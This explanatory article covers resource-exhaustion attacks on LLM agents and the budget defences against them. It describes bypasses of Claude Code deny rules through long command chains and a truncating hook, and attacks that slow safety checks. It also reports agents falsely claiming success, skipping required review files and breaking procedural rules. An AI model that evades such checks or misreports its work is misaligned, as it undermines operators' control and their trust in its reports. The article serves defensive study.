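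None of the 69 attacks would have reached the shop's $5 budget, so the host would have had no reason to stop the agent, and the shop would have paid for all of them in full. If every task used the attacker's tool, 10,000 tasks a month would cost about $7,150 at the median cost of an attack, compared with $140 at the median of 1.4 cents for an honest task. A small shop would certainly notice that increase.

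These prices are a rough guide. There were only nine honest sessions, on a different task from the attacks, and the list prices leave out discounts for cached text.

The results varied widely between models. With one Llama model, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two calls. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the ratio correlated with the average number of turns (0.79). Some of this correlation is built into the measure, since the total grows with every call even without an attack.

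A better test of how much the number of calls matters is to hold it fixed. When Zhang and colleagues did this with a four-call task, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31% over an honest session, and one of them cost 12% less. Most of the expense in the larger experiment probably came from keeping the agent busy, so a strict cap on calls would prevent much of it. The drawback is that it would also stop honest tasks that need many calls. (The team tested several limits in the host as well, including budgets that grow as the agent makes progress.)

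### Safeguards in the tools themselves

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The software on the tool's side is called an MCP server. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories that contained MCP servers or the code that carries their messages. They looked for limits on the amount of text, the rate of requests, repeated calls and spending.

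Only 17 of the 95 repositories had a safeguard that the team could verify. One of these safeguards limited cost, and no repository had all four kinds. Given the sample size, the true share of repositories with a safeguard is plausibly between about 12% and 27%.

Agents that use the other 78 repositories may still be protected. An operator may set limits when installing the server, which a code audit would miss, and the host may have its own limits. The developers of MCP's Python toolkit closed the team's report of the problem, replying that the host application is responsible for limiting what goes back into the model.

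That seems right for this kind of attack, because an attacker who controls the server can remove a safeguard placed there. But it means everyone who writes a host has to add the safeguard themselves, and Hou and colleagues found in their scan of public agent projects that some hosts lack it.

### Other attacks and their measurements

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, also studied malicious MCP servers, but they counted the tokens the model wrote instead of those it read. They ran six models in a simulator on two standard sets of tool-use tasks. The average output per task rose about 66-fold in the mildest case and 658-fold in the worst, where it went from 87 tokens to 57,255.

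Under attack, the agents usually still gave the right answer. One Llama model completed 96.2% of its tasks on one of the two sets, compared with 98.1% normally. Monitors that reviewed the agent's work for suspicious or unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, presumably because only the text's length was harmful.

The attack also slowed other jobs on the same hardware to about half their normal speed, including jobs for people who weren't using the malicious tool. An operator that runs its own models may therefore notice slow service before it notices a higher electricity bill, even though energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

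Zhou and colleagues tried caps on tokens and tool calls as a defence. The caps limited the cost of each task, but with most models the attack still worked and used as much of the allowance as it could. With a $5 budget, a successful attack could therefore cost the shop up to $5.

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) placed a malicious server among ordinary tools. Each of the agent's calls looked reasonable, but together they formed a loop. According to Zhang and colleagues, this attack increased token use by as much as 142-fold. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* reports that the loops also made the agents worse at their tasks, which gives users a better chance of noticing the attack.

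The most realistic measurements come from *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026), which tested a malicious skill. A skill is an add-on with instructions for a particular kind of task. Dong and Lu installed theirs in a full copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and ran the agent on three commercial models. The skill raised total input to between 2.74 and 16.40 times that of a normal request.

The model with the largest relative increase in cost did not have the largest increase in dollars. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the heaviest version of the attack raised the cost of a request almost 15-fold, from about 2 cents to 29 cents. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost rose only 5.4-fold, from 19 cents to $1.01, but the increase in dollars was about three times as large. The Claude agent also failed to return the expected result.

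More than 90% of the input in those two cases was cached text. Dong and Lu calculated the costs without a caching discount and describe them as upper bounds. Caching makes each repeated token cheaper, but the agent still made the extra calls and the user still waited for them. One attacked Gemini session took 56 seconds longer than normal.

An agent can run out of memory or disk space as well as money. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, presents AgentDoS, a tool that looks for ways to exhaust an agent's memory or disk space. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, and 15 of the flaws have entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

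One of those agents did limit each download to 30 seconds, which restricted each file to roughly 300 megabytes, and it capped the number of messages in a session. But these limits reset with each new session while the downloaded files stayed on disk, so files from many sessions could fill it. The host could fix this by limiting total storage or by deleting the files when a session closes. Luo and colleagues caution that very strict limits could block legitimate work, since an agent doing a literature review may need to download many papers.

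Other attacks target time as well as money. *OTora* (2026) describes attacks that make an agent miss its deadline or exceed its cost budget while still giving the right answer, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how an attacker can slow down the safety check instead of the agent.

### Why the ratios don't form a ranking

The table shows why these figures can't be ranked or used to conclude that one attack is twenty times as bad as another.

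| Source | Largest figure | What it compares | Where the agents ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293× | All input in a session with the input of its first call | A test program using several model services |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658× | Output under attack with output in honest runs | A simulator |
| Dong and Lu | 16.40× | All input under attack with all input in a normal request | A full OpenClaw installation |

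Suppose an honest task takes 10 calls and an attack stretches it to 20, with the same prompt and result lengths as before. Total input rises from 41,500 tokens to 153,000. Three measures give different ratios for this attack, all of them correct. The ratio is 3.7 by the measure that Dong and Lu used and 153 by the measure in *Persistent Billable State*. If the model wrote 50 tokens per call, its output would only double, so the ratio would be 2 by the measure in *Beyond Max Tokens*.

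The models, the tasks and the limits on how long an agent could continue also differ. The AgentDoS result can't go in the table because it is a count of flaws. An operator would learn more about what an attack could cost by running an ordinary task and an attacked one on the same agent and comparing the bills, the number of calls and the waiting times.

### Attacks, bugs and missing evidence

It is unclear how often outsiders use up the budgets of real users' agents. In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack on a serverless system. Zhang and colleagues say they did not estimate how common their attack is or what would motivate attackers. The experiments show what can happen once an attacker controls a tool that an agent uses, but they do not measure how often attackers gain that control.

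Accidental overruns are better documented. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, all from public reports about 21 software projects. The largest loss, reported by a single user, was about $2,150. Retry loops were the most common problem in Khan's wider catalogue, with 27 of its 110 entries. Khan treats the cases as software failures and warns against using them to estimate how common overruns are, because the search targeted projects where people had complained about costs.

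Agents can also waste resources when nobody is trying to make them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, chat and files. The agents got stuck in long conversations that used up resources, and they responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

These attacks are hard to count because a successful one can look like a bug. The victim may see a correct answer, a larger bill and a long list of plausible tool calls. Some overruns that people report as bugs could be attacks, and many victims may never investigate a bill that is a few dollars too high. But attacks may also be rare, since running up someone else's bill earns the attacker nothing directly, whereas a stolen access key can be used or sold.

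Operators could find out more by recording what each task costs and which tools it used. If refunds that involve one courier's website cost ten times as much as the rest, the shop should look into it, whether the cause is an attacker or a badly designed page. It can shorten the results from that site or stop using it before it knows which.

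## Fixed budgets compared with budgets released in stages

Records of past spending can help an operator identify expensive tools, but the host still has to decide when to stop an agent mid-task. With a fixed budget, the host applies the same limit to every task. It can instead start the agent on a small budget and release more when it has evidence of progress. A long, legitimate task then gets the budget it needs, while an attack that only keeps the agent busy uses up its budget early.

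### Four limits in the host

Zhang and colleagues, whose attack measurements appear in the previous section, also built a defence. They set four limits in the host and tested them at three settings.

| What the host limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session / per model call | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 |
| Growth in input from one model call to the next | 5,000 tokens, or 2 times the first input | 10,000 tokens, or 3 times the first input | 50,000 tokens, or 10 times the first input |
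| Turns in a row with tool calls / tool calls per turn / tool calls in total | 3 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 15 | 10 / 5 / 30 |
| Cost per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit has two parts because a jump that is normal for a large task can be suspicious in a small one. It applies only to jumps over 2,000 tokens, and it compares them with the first input. Suppose the shop's refund agent starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions and a courier's page adds 7,000. The moderate setting would stop the agent because the page adds seven times the first input. If the agent had started with 5,000 tokens, the same page would add only 1.4 times the first input, and the agent could continue.

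The host has to apply these limits before the next model call, because that is when the provider first charges for a new tool result. If the host measures the result first, it can shorten it, drop it or end the task before paying for it.

The cost limit can still overshoot by the price of one call, as the spending cap in Anthropic's kit can. Khan found the same weakness in the spending controls that developers commonly add to agents, and recommends reserving a cautious estimate of the price before each call. With Khan's default estimate, the reservation is four to six times the real cost. A business that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each could have $3,000 a day set aside in a prepaid account to cover $500 of use. Counting the tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

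Helper agents that share a budget can also overspend it even if each one checks the balance first. If 50 cents remain, two helpers can each see enough for a 40-cent call and together spend 80 cents. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, therefore separates checking the balance from reserving money, which sets an amount aside until the host knows the real cost. In Khan's test, helpers with an unprotected shared counter overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent when the software locked the counter during each reservation.

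### What the fixed limits stopped

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against each of the three settings, and the limits stopped the attack in all 123 replays. The growth limit acted first on 40 of the recordings and the token limit on the other one. A replay shows where a limit would have ended a recorded session, but not what an attacker would have tried next. The team also built attack traces with knowledge of the moderate settings. Some of the limits missed these traces, but another limit stopped each one by the time it had cost about 10.5 cents.

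In live sessions, the limits also stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and a provider's own cap on request size ended the other two.

A simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, also did fairly well. It stopped every attack in recordings of all six kinds, and it would not have interrupted any of 1,050 short honest sessions. But it acted later than a version of the growth limit, at the model's turn 4.67 on average compared with 2.33. The ceiling let through 26.1% of the attack's usage before it acted, and the growth limit let through 5.1%. If those shares applied to the median attack of about 72 cents, the shop would lose 19 cents per task with the ceiling and 4 cents with the growth limit. The difference is small for one refund but comes to about $1,500 over 10,000 attacked tasks.

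The original growth limit wrongly stopped two of the 1,050 honest sessions, both of which started with unusually small prompts. After seeing these two errors, the team added a correction for small prompts, and the comparison with the ceiling uses the corrected version.

The depth cap, which limits the number of turns in a row with tool calls, did much worse on honest work. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 workflows of eight or twelve steps, such as reconciling data or reviewing a policy. The moderate cap of five interrupted every workflow at turn 6, as designed, because the tasks needed more steps than it allowed. In a separate test, agents completed all 20 honest tasks, but those tasks had only four steps each. Even an ordinary refund that needs six calls in a row would exceed the cap.

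Loosening the cap to the relaxed setting of ten turns would be enough for the 20 workflows with eight steps but presumably not for the 40 with twelve. It would also give an attacker twice as many turns.

### What a fixed budget costs honest users

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) measured the harm done by a fixed token budget when no attacker was present. They had an open model repair faulty Python programs, with a budget that covered roughly two attempts at each program. The main test used 136 programs and four runs of each.

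The budget reduced the share of runs that fixed the program from 73.5% to 53.5%, and the tokens spent per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. Without the budget, a quarter of the runs reached a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, so much of the saving probably came from ending hopeless runs early. A company might accept the lower success rate in exchange for the savings if it can send the unfinished repairs to a programmer, but a customer waiting for a refund probably wouldn't.

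Telling the agent about its budget did not help. Agents that knew the limit fixed 57.9% of the programs, compared with 60.7% when the instructions contained an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead, a difference within the range of chance. The comparison needed the irrelevant sentence because adding it produced better results than adding nothing. Better models may not solve this. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how much more budget they would need and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. An agent's general ability correlated with its skill at these tasks at only about 0.35.

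Choosing the right budget is also hard for the operator. Nabi and colleagues cite a finding that the same coding task can use thirty times as many tokens in one run as in another. A budget large enough for the runs that use the most tokens leaves a lot of room for waste in the runs that need few.

### Releasing steps and money during the task

Zhang and colleagues responded to the interrupted workflows by changing the depth cap to let a long task continue as long as its history isn't growing too much. The depth cap then interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But the team had designed the new rule using the same 60 workflows, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

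The $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven of the 60, so the team also tried releasing money in stages. The agent starts with a limit of $0.10, which rises to $0.13 once the host has verified seven of ten milestones. After all ten, it rises to $0.16, which leaves some money for writing the final answer. The limit does not rise if the agent or a tool only claims progress.

To test the schedule, the team ran 24 new workflows twice on a Mistral model, once with the staged budget and once with a fixed $0.10. The other three limits were off. Agents completed 22 of the 24 tasks with the staged budget and 13 with the fixed one. Tool failures ended two tasks in each group, and the fixed budget stopped the other nine. Each of those nine tasks had passed nine of its ten milestones, so the operator paid about ten cents per task and got no answer.

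Zhang and colleagues warn against crediting the gain to staging, because the staged budget also allowed up to 60% more spending. The average session cost 11.3 cents with the staged budget and 9.9 cents with the fixed one. The order of the runs may also have affected the result. Eight of the nine stops occurred when the fixed budget ran first. When it ran second, the provider recognized much more of the input from the earlier run and charged less for it, so ten cents paid for more work.

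A fixed budget of $0.16 would have been a better comparison. The staged budget never exceeds $0.16, so the fixed one would have allowed every call that the staged one did. Staging therefore can't help honest agents finish more tasks than a fixed budget set at the same maximum. Its advantage would have to come from tasks that stall. If an attack kept 10,000 tasks from reaching the seventh milestone, the shop would lose about $1,000 with the staged budget and $1,600 with a fixed $0.16. The experiment couldn't measure this saving because it had no attacker.

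In a smaller test of 12 other workflows on a different model, agents with the staged budget completed nine, and the limits interrupted none of the 12. This is encouraging, but a defence that interrupts one legitimate task in five would still have about a 7% chance of interrupting none in a test this small.

### Budgets for each subtask

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen and colleagues, November 2026) uses verified progress throughout the task. The host divides the work into subtasks before the agent starts and fixes which ones depend on which. A refund might have four subtasks: find the order, confirm the return, pay the customer and send a message. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add a new one, because each subtask comes with money to spend.

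When a subtask becomes available, the host gives it a token budget once. The budget is

B = 1.02 × max(D, q)

where D is an estimate of what a demanding subtask needs and q is the most that the first model call could use. The host calculates D from earlier honest tasks. It takes the most expensive subtask in each, finds the level that 95% of them stay within, and adjusts the result after checking it against tasks left out of the calculation. If D is 40,000 tokens and q is 18,000, the subtask gets 40,800.

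D is the same for every subtask in a given type of business, so looking up an order gets as large a budget as the most demanding step. The budget is therefore less likely to stop honest work, but an attacker can waste more on the easy steps. The formula also needs at least 19 earlier tasks to produce a value. The smallest of the five domains tested had only three, and it is unclear how the host set the budget there.

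Every model call then goes through a gateway in the host. The gateway reserves the call's highest possible cost, sends the call, records the actual cost and returns the difference to the subtask's budget. It also withholds the result until it has checked for unwanted side effects. The reservation keeps the total under the limit only if the provider enforces the maximum length of each response. Khan warns that this fails for some reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the usual length setting does not limit. If a call costs more than its reservation, the host in Chen and colleagues' design ends the task.

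At the end of a subtask, the host checks the business's own records, such as the order database. If they show that the subtask is complete, the host issues a certificate that unlocks the next one. The agent's claim to have finished has no effect. The host also replaces the subtask's history with a short set of facts, so a huge tool result doesn't stay in the agent's context for the rest of the task. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar summary on the 12 tasks that agents mostly failed when the host deleted earlier results. With the summary, agents completed 10 of the 12 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. On a related set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 30% more than summarizing.

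If the subtask runs out of tokens, repeats the same error or makes no progress, the host freezes it. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask does not give it a new budget. The host can only draw on a recovery pool, which is 10% of the total budget, set aside at the start and never refilled. All subtasks share this pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts.

Suppose the refund task has a total limit of 200,000 tokens, which leaves 20,000 for recovery. If a faulty courier page uses up the 40,800 tokens for confirming the return, the host can use at most 20,000 more on that step. The host restarts the step from facts it has verified and leaves out the suspect page content. If a payment is interrupted, the host checks whether the money was sent before retrying, so the customer isn't refunded twice, and it doesn't retry if it can't tell.

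### How well the subtask budgets worked

Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers of businesses such as airlines and shops. For comparison, they ran an agent with the same subtasks but no token budgets, certificates or recovery pool.

On honest tasks, the defence did not lower the overall success rate and barely changed token use. With a Qwen model, the agent completed 76% of tasks both with and without the defence, which raised token use by 0.2%. With a DeepSeek model, the agent completed 86% of tasks with the defence and 83% without it, and the defence lowered token use by 1.4%. Results for single domains varied more. With Qwen, the defence lowered success on retail tasks from 69% to 64% and raised success on airline tasks from 90% to 100%, though the airline gain was only two tasks.

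The table shows the results with Qwen under three kinds of attack. The last column averages the results over four levels of intensity, and the other columns show the results at the highest level.

| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | Tokens per task with it | Change in success with the defence | Success with / without the recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points | 58% / 21% |
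| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points | 64% / 23% |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points | 55% / 31% |

The defence saved the most on oversized results. At $3 per million tokens, the cost of a task would fall from about $2.74 to $0.63. Even without the defence, the shop's $5 budget would not have stopped the agent. With DeepSeek, token use fell by a similar proportion, from about 720,000 to 186,000. Repeated errors used few extra tokens in the first place, so the defence saved little on them.

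The defence reduced token use by 22.5% against text that stays in the history, but success at the highest level fell to 43%, compared with 57% for the agent without the defence. An attacker who wanted to stop customers from getting refunds would therefore have done better against the defended agent.

The recovery pool made the largest difference. Without it, the defended agent completed only 21% to 31% of the tasks under attack, because a subtask that had used up its budget could not continue. A strict budget for each subtask would therefore have saved money mostly by leaving customers' tasks unfinished. With the pool, the agent completed 55% to 64% of the tasks, and recovery used less than 40% of the pool on average, or under 4% of the total budget. After repeated errors, 59% of the frozen subtasks eventually finished, compared with 77% and 81% after the other two attacks.

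These results don't show that subtask budgets are better than one well-chosen total, because the agent used for comparison had no token budget. A fixed limit of 220,000 tokens would also have kept the largest attack below that number. It would have stopped many telecom tasks that weren't under attack, which averaged about 300,000 tokens with the defence, but a separate fixed limit for each domain might have avoided that. The attacks also followed a set pattern, with at most four injections of text or errors per task, and did not adapt to the defence. Someone who controls a tool could keep injecting text or errors for as long as the agent uses it.

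### Whether the host can verify progress

Both designs need a host that can tell whether the agent is making progress or merely acting. Zhang and colleagues could verify milestones exactly because they had written the tasks and fixed the correct answers in advance. Chen and colleagues assume that the business keeps a reliable record of what happened. That is realistic for a refund, since the shop's payment system records whether the money went out. But the courier may be the only one who knows whether a parcel came back. If the host reads the courier's page to verify the return, it trusts the same outsider the budget is meant to guard against.

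An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied τ²-bench runs by eight model families. Agents claimed success in almost half of the airline and retail tasks they failed. In another benchmark, with older models, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they reported a result.

Asking a second model to judge the work hardly helped. The best judge scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, largely because the judges took confident closing messages as evidence of success. False claims were much rarer in the telecom tasks, at 3% of failures. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the outcome independently, although other differences between the tasks may also have contributed.

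A program that inspects the result is harder to fool, but somebody has to write one for every kind of task. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write these checks. Those written by 19 models rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. The checks did worst on tasks that change stored data, such as issuing a refund, where they accepted an average of 27.7% of correct solutions. In one banking task, a check rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup.

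With a staged budget, rejecting good work usually does more harm than accepting bad work. In the schedule that Zhang and colleagues tested, the operator risks at most another six cents if the host wrongly accepts a milestone, but a wrongful rejection may stop a legitimate task just before it finishes. When each step has to pass before the next can begin, the chance of a wrongful rejection grows with the number of steps. With ten steps and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each, only about 60% of legitimate tasks would finish.

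Many of the bad checks are easy to find. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections came from checks that failed every solution, correct or not. An operator could catch these by running each check on one known correct solution before it controls any money. To find the rest, the operator would need to run each check on several correct solutions that reach the goal in different ways.

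People write faulty checks too. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 112 retail results from τ²-bench, the benchmark behind the success rates in *Bounded Autonomy*. The experts disagreed with 11 of them. The benchmark had failed eight correct runs and passed three incorrect ones. In one of those three, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a person without making either return. The benchmark counted this as a success because its expected result was an unchanged database. A host that used a check like this would release more money to an agent that hadn't done its task.

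Even when the final record is right, the agent may have skipped a step along the way. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that an older Claude model broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs that earned a perfect score on τ²-bench. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". For example, a refund agent might pay the right amount without confirming who the customer is. The shop could reasonably release the tokens for the next step, but it shouldn't treat the completed milestone as proof that the payment was proper.

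Some work leaves no record that would show whether to release the next stage of a budget. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A host can count the files an agent opens, but the count doesn't show whether the agent examined them. A search for the cause of a software fault may also produce nothing for an hour and then succeed in a minute. A staged budget would stop that search when the first stage ran out. For such tasks the operator still needs a fixed maximum, based on what similar work has needed before, and perhaps a person who can raise it.

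## Caps on how much a safety check reads

Safety checks also take time and money, so engineers limit them too. A host may scan only the first few thousand characters of a message or the first 50 parts of a command, or it may give a classifier two seconds to return a result. Engineers usually base these caps on normal use, so honest users rarely exceed them. But when input does exceed a cap, the agent may act on material that the check didn't read.

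Having a second model read the agent's whole history before each action can roughly double the input tokens a task uses. In the earlier example of a task with 20 model calls, the total would rise from 153,000 to about 306,000. The host could instead give the second model only the latest 2,000 tokens, which would add at most 40,000. But with tool results of 700 tokens each, the second model would see fewer than three results at a time, and soon would no longer see the customer's original request.

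A model also has a context window, the most text it can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for Claude Code, some sessions grew too long for the classifier that approves actions in auto mode, so Claude Code asked the user for permission to start a helper agent. Anthropic treated the request as a bug and fixed it in version 2.1.108. Removing such a request is safe only if the host has another way to judge the action, such as giving the classifier a shorter history that still contains the relevant information.

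### The 50-subcommand cap in Claude Code

Claude Code does much of its work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. One line can chain many commands, and Claude Code splits such a line into subcommands. Users can write deny rules that block certain commands, allow rules that approve commands without asking, and ask rules that always request approval. A company might block programs that send files over the internet and allow its usual programming tools.

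Claude Code used to analyse every subcommand, but very long chains froze the interface. Anthropic solved this by capping the analysis at 50 subcommands. If a command had more, Claude Code skipped the analysis for the whole command, including the deny-rule checks, and asked the user for approval. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) quotes the code comment explaining the limit: "Fifty is generous: legitimate user commands don't split that wide."

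The security vendor Adversa AI reported the flaw within days of Anthropic accidentally publishing Claude Code's source code on March 31, 2026. Its report, *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, describes a test in which a deny rule prohibited one program. Claude Code blocked the program when it appeared alone, but when it was part of a chain of 51 subcommands, Claude Code asked the user whether to proceed and would have run it if the user agreed.

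Above the cap, a command that broke a deny rule triggered the same approval request as a long but harmless one. The request was less strict than the rule it replaced, because a deny rule is meant to stop anyone from approving the command in a hurry.

The engineers' assumption about normal use was reasonable for people typing commands, but an agent can write a chain of any length and may take the steps from a file that a stranger wrote. Claude Code reads an instructions file in each project it opens, so someone who publishes a project can influence which commands the agent writes. Adversa AI also doubts that a chain of 50 commands is unusual, since a large project can have that many build steps. If so, some honest users would have seen the permission request regularly and may have got used to approving it.

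The user could see from the request that the command had too many subcommands to check individually, but not that a deny rule would have blocked it. Adversa AI's description of the failure as silent is therefore a little strong. In Adversa AI's tests, the Claude model also refused some obviously malicious commands, although it might not have refused a more plausible set of build instructions.

A request for approval gives no protection if software approves it automatically. This is a particular risk in the pipelines that build and test code, which usually run with no one watching. Salmon (2026), in *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows*, reports that many companies already use automatic approval in these pipelines. Adversa AI says that Claude Code's non-interactive mode approves such requests automatically.

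That probably depends on the settings. In *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates*, Ishikawa (2026) asked Claude Code in non-interactive mode to write a file in a folder that no allow rule covered, and Claude Code did not create the file. The test used a July version and a different tool, so it can't show what happened to long commands in March. But it suggests that the most exposed pipelines were those whose owners had turned on automatic approval.

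Adversa AI blames the flaw on the price of tokens and expects companies to skip more checks as AI becomes more expensive to provide. This case is weak evidence for that prediction, because a frozen interface led to the cap, and Adversa AI itself describes comparing a command with deny rules as cheap text matching.

### Which version fixed the flaw

On April 4, Adversa AI wrote that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90. Anthropic's release notes do not clearly confirm this. The notes for that version list a fix for weakened deny rules for PowerShell, a shell used mainly on Windows, but Adversa AI had found the flaw in the code for Bash, a shell common on Linux. Later versions fixed related problems.

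| Version | Date in 2026 | Relevant change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.90 | April 1 | PowerShell deny rules no longer weaken when Claude Code cannot parse a command | Anthropic |
| 2.1.98 | April 9 | Bash deny rules no longer turn into requests for approval in certain chained commands; compound commands no longer skip required requests | Anthropic |
| 2.1.101 | April 10 | An add-on program can no longer turn a deny rule into a request for approval | Anthropic |
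| 2.1.214 | July 18 | Commands over 10,000 characters never run automatically and always prompt the user | Ishikawa |

The limit of 50 does not appear in any of these entries. Version 2.1.90 may well include the fix, but an operator who relies on deny rules should install a recent version and test the rules on both long and short commands.

The July change also sets a cap and requests approval for anything above it, but this approval can't be automatic, which removes the main danger in pipelines. The change is less helpful to a person at a keyboard, who is unlikely to read several pages of commands before deciding.

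### The 500-character cap in a hook

A similar flaw, CVE-2026-73614, affected Network-AI, a separate product that can screen Claude Code's commands. It does this through a hook, a small program that the host runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. VulnCheck's *Network-AI ClaudeHookBridge Deny Pattern Bypass via Truncation* explains that the hook compared only the first 500 characters of a command with the operator's deny patterns, but Claude Code then ran the whole command. The developers fixed the flaw in version 5.15.1.

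Five hundred characters is about 80 words, so an ordinary build command could exceed the cap. The flaw scored 8.7 out of 10 for severity on the newer version of the standard scale, and Rapid7 lists a score of 8.8 on the older one. The scores are high because an attacker who gets past the deny patterns could read data, change it, and disrupt the system. They measure potential harm and don't measure how often anyone has exploited the flaw.

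Network-AI's cap was worse than Claude Code's in one respect. Claude Code prompted the user when a command was too long to check. Network-AI's hook cut the command to its first 500 characters and checked only those, so a forbidden instruction after that point had no effect on the result. An operator can't set a policy for unchecked text if the check reports that the whole command passed.

### Checking exactly what will run

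VulnCheck classifies the Network-AI flaw as an "interpretation conflict", which means that two programs treat the same input differently. Length is only one way for this to happen. Anthropic fixed several others in Claude Code in the spring of 2026:

- Some allow rules checked the file path that the agent requested, but not the file that a link at that path led to.
- A hook could change a tool call while handling a request for permission, and Claude Code did not compare the new version with the deny rules.
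- The session record did not always show the whole of a multi-line command, so a person reading it could miss part of what ran.
- Files could change between a permission check and the unpacking of an archive.

A host can avoid most of these problems by preparing the action completely, checking that final version and running it without further changes. If anything changes after the check, the host has to check again.

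*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for robots that language models control, comes close to this. The host translates each proposed action into a standard form with fields for the object, the destination and numerical limits. If a required field is missing or ambiguous, the host rejects the action or asks for clarification. A separate program called a gate then compares the fields with a mission that the operator has signed. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a translation error could make two different actions look the same to the gate. A host can reduce that risk by running the standard form instead of the model's original text.

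Some material will still be too long to check. Adversa AI suggested three repairs for Claude Code. Anthropic could block every command above the cap, which required changing one line of code. It could copy the approach of a newer parser in the same codebase, which checked the deny rules before it stopped analyzing a long command. That parser was not active in public versions. Adversa AI recommends the third option, which is to compare every subcommand with the deny rules first and cap only the slower analysis.

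Suppose it takes 0.1 milliseconds to compare a subcommand with the deny rules and 100 milliseconds to analyse it fully. For a command with 200 subcommands, the comparison takes 20 milliseconds and the full analysis takes 20 seconds, so only the full analysis needs a cap. The host still has to decide what to do with subcommands beyond the cap that match no deny rule, because they may be dangerous in ways the rules don't cover.

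Blocking commands that are too long to check completely would often inconvenience honest users only slightly. The agent can split a 120-step build into three commands of 40 steps each, and the host can check all three completely. Deny rules apply to each subcommand separately, so they work equally well on the shorter commands. A check for dangerous combinations of subcommands would also need to see the earlier commands.

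Splitting doesn't suit every kind of material. If the shop's classifier reads only the first 4,000 characters of a complaint, the host can give the agent only those characters. The agent then can't follow an instruction hidden further down, but it may also miss the customer's order number.

Anthropic reported a problem of this kind in Claude Code's tool for reading web pages. The tool limits how much of a page the agent receives, and on some pages styling code used up that limit before the tool reached the text. In April, Anthropic changed the tool to remove styling code first. A host that cleans up pages this way should do so before the safety check, so that the classifier and the agent receive the same text.

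### When a check runs out of time

A time limit is harder to set than a length limit because a check that finishes quickly in the morning may time out in the afternoon, when the service is busy. Average speed can be misleading. Chepuri and Srivastava argue that for robots, rare long pauses matter more than the mean, so they recommend also measuring the slowest 5% and 1% of checks.

Suppose the shop sets a time limit that 99% of checks meet, and the host checks every tool call. An ordinary refund with six calls then has about a 6% chance of at least one timeout, and a task that uses all 20 calls has an 18% chance. If the host blocks an action whenever its check times out, it will interrupt about 6% of these refunds even without an attack.

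Retrying helps if the delays are random. One retry cuts the chance that a check fails from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of interrupting a six-call refund to about 0.06%. But a busy service is often still busy a moment later, and text that slows the check once will probably slow it again.

*From Shield to Target*, the June 2026 paper on slowing down safety checks, also looked at limiting how much a model-based check can write. *From Shield to Target* reports that a hard limit only changed the kind of failure, with either unreviewed actions or blocked work for legitimate users. A larger or smaller limit can't remove this choice, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens when there is no verdict. (The same decision is necessary when a model refuses to judge the material.)

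### Policies for a missing verdict

AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary actions, rejecting them if the mission has expired, a field is missing or the gate has an error. Stopping everything could be dangerous for a robot that is holding something heavy or blocking a corridor, so Chepuri and Srivastava propose a small set of emergency actions that the operator approves in advance. The robot can stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help.

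Even these actions need conditions, because an attacker could fake an emergency to make the robot abandon its delivery. In an early test, the gate accepted a return to base because the operator's signed mission did not require the battery to be low. Once Chepuri and Srivastava added that condition, the gate rejected the same action.

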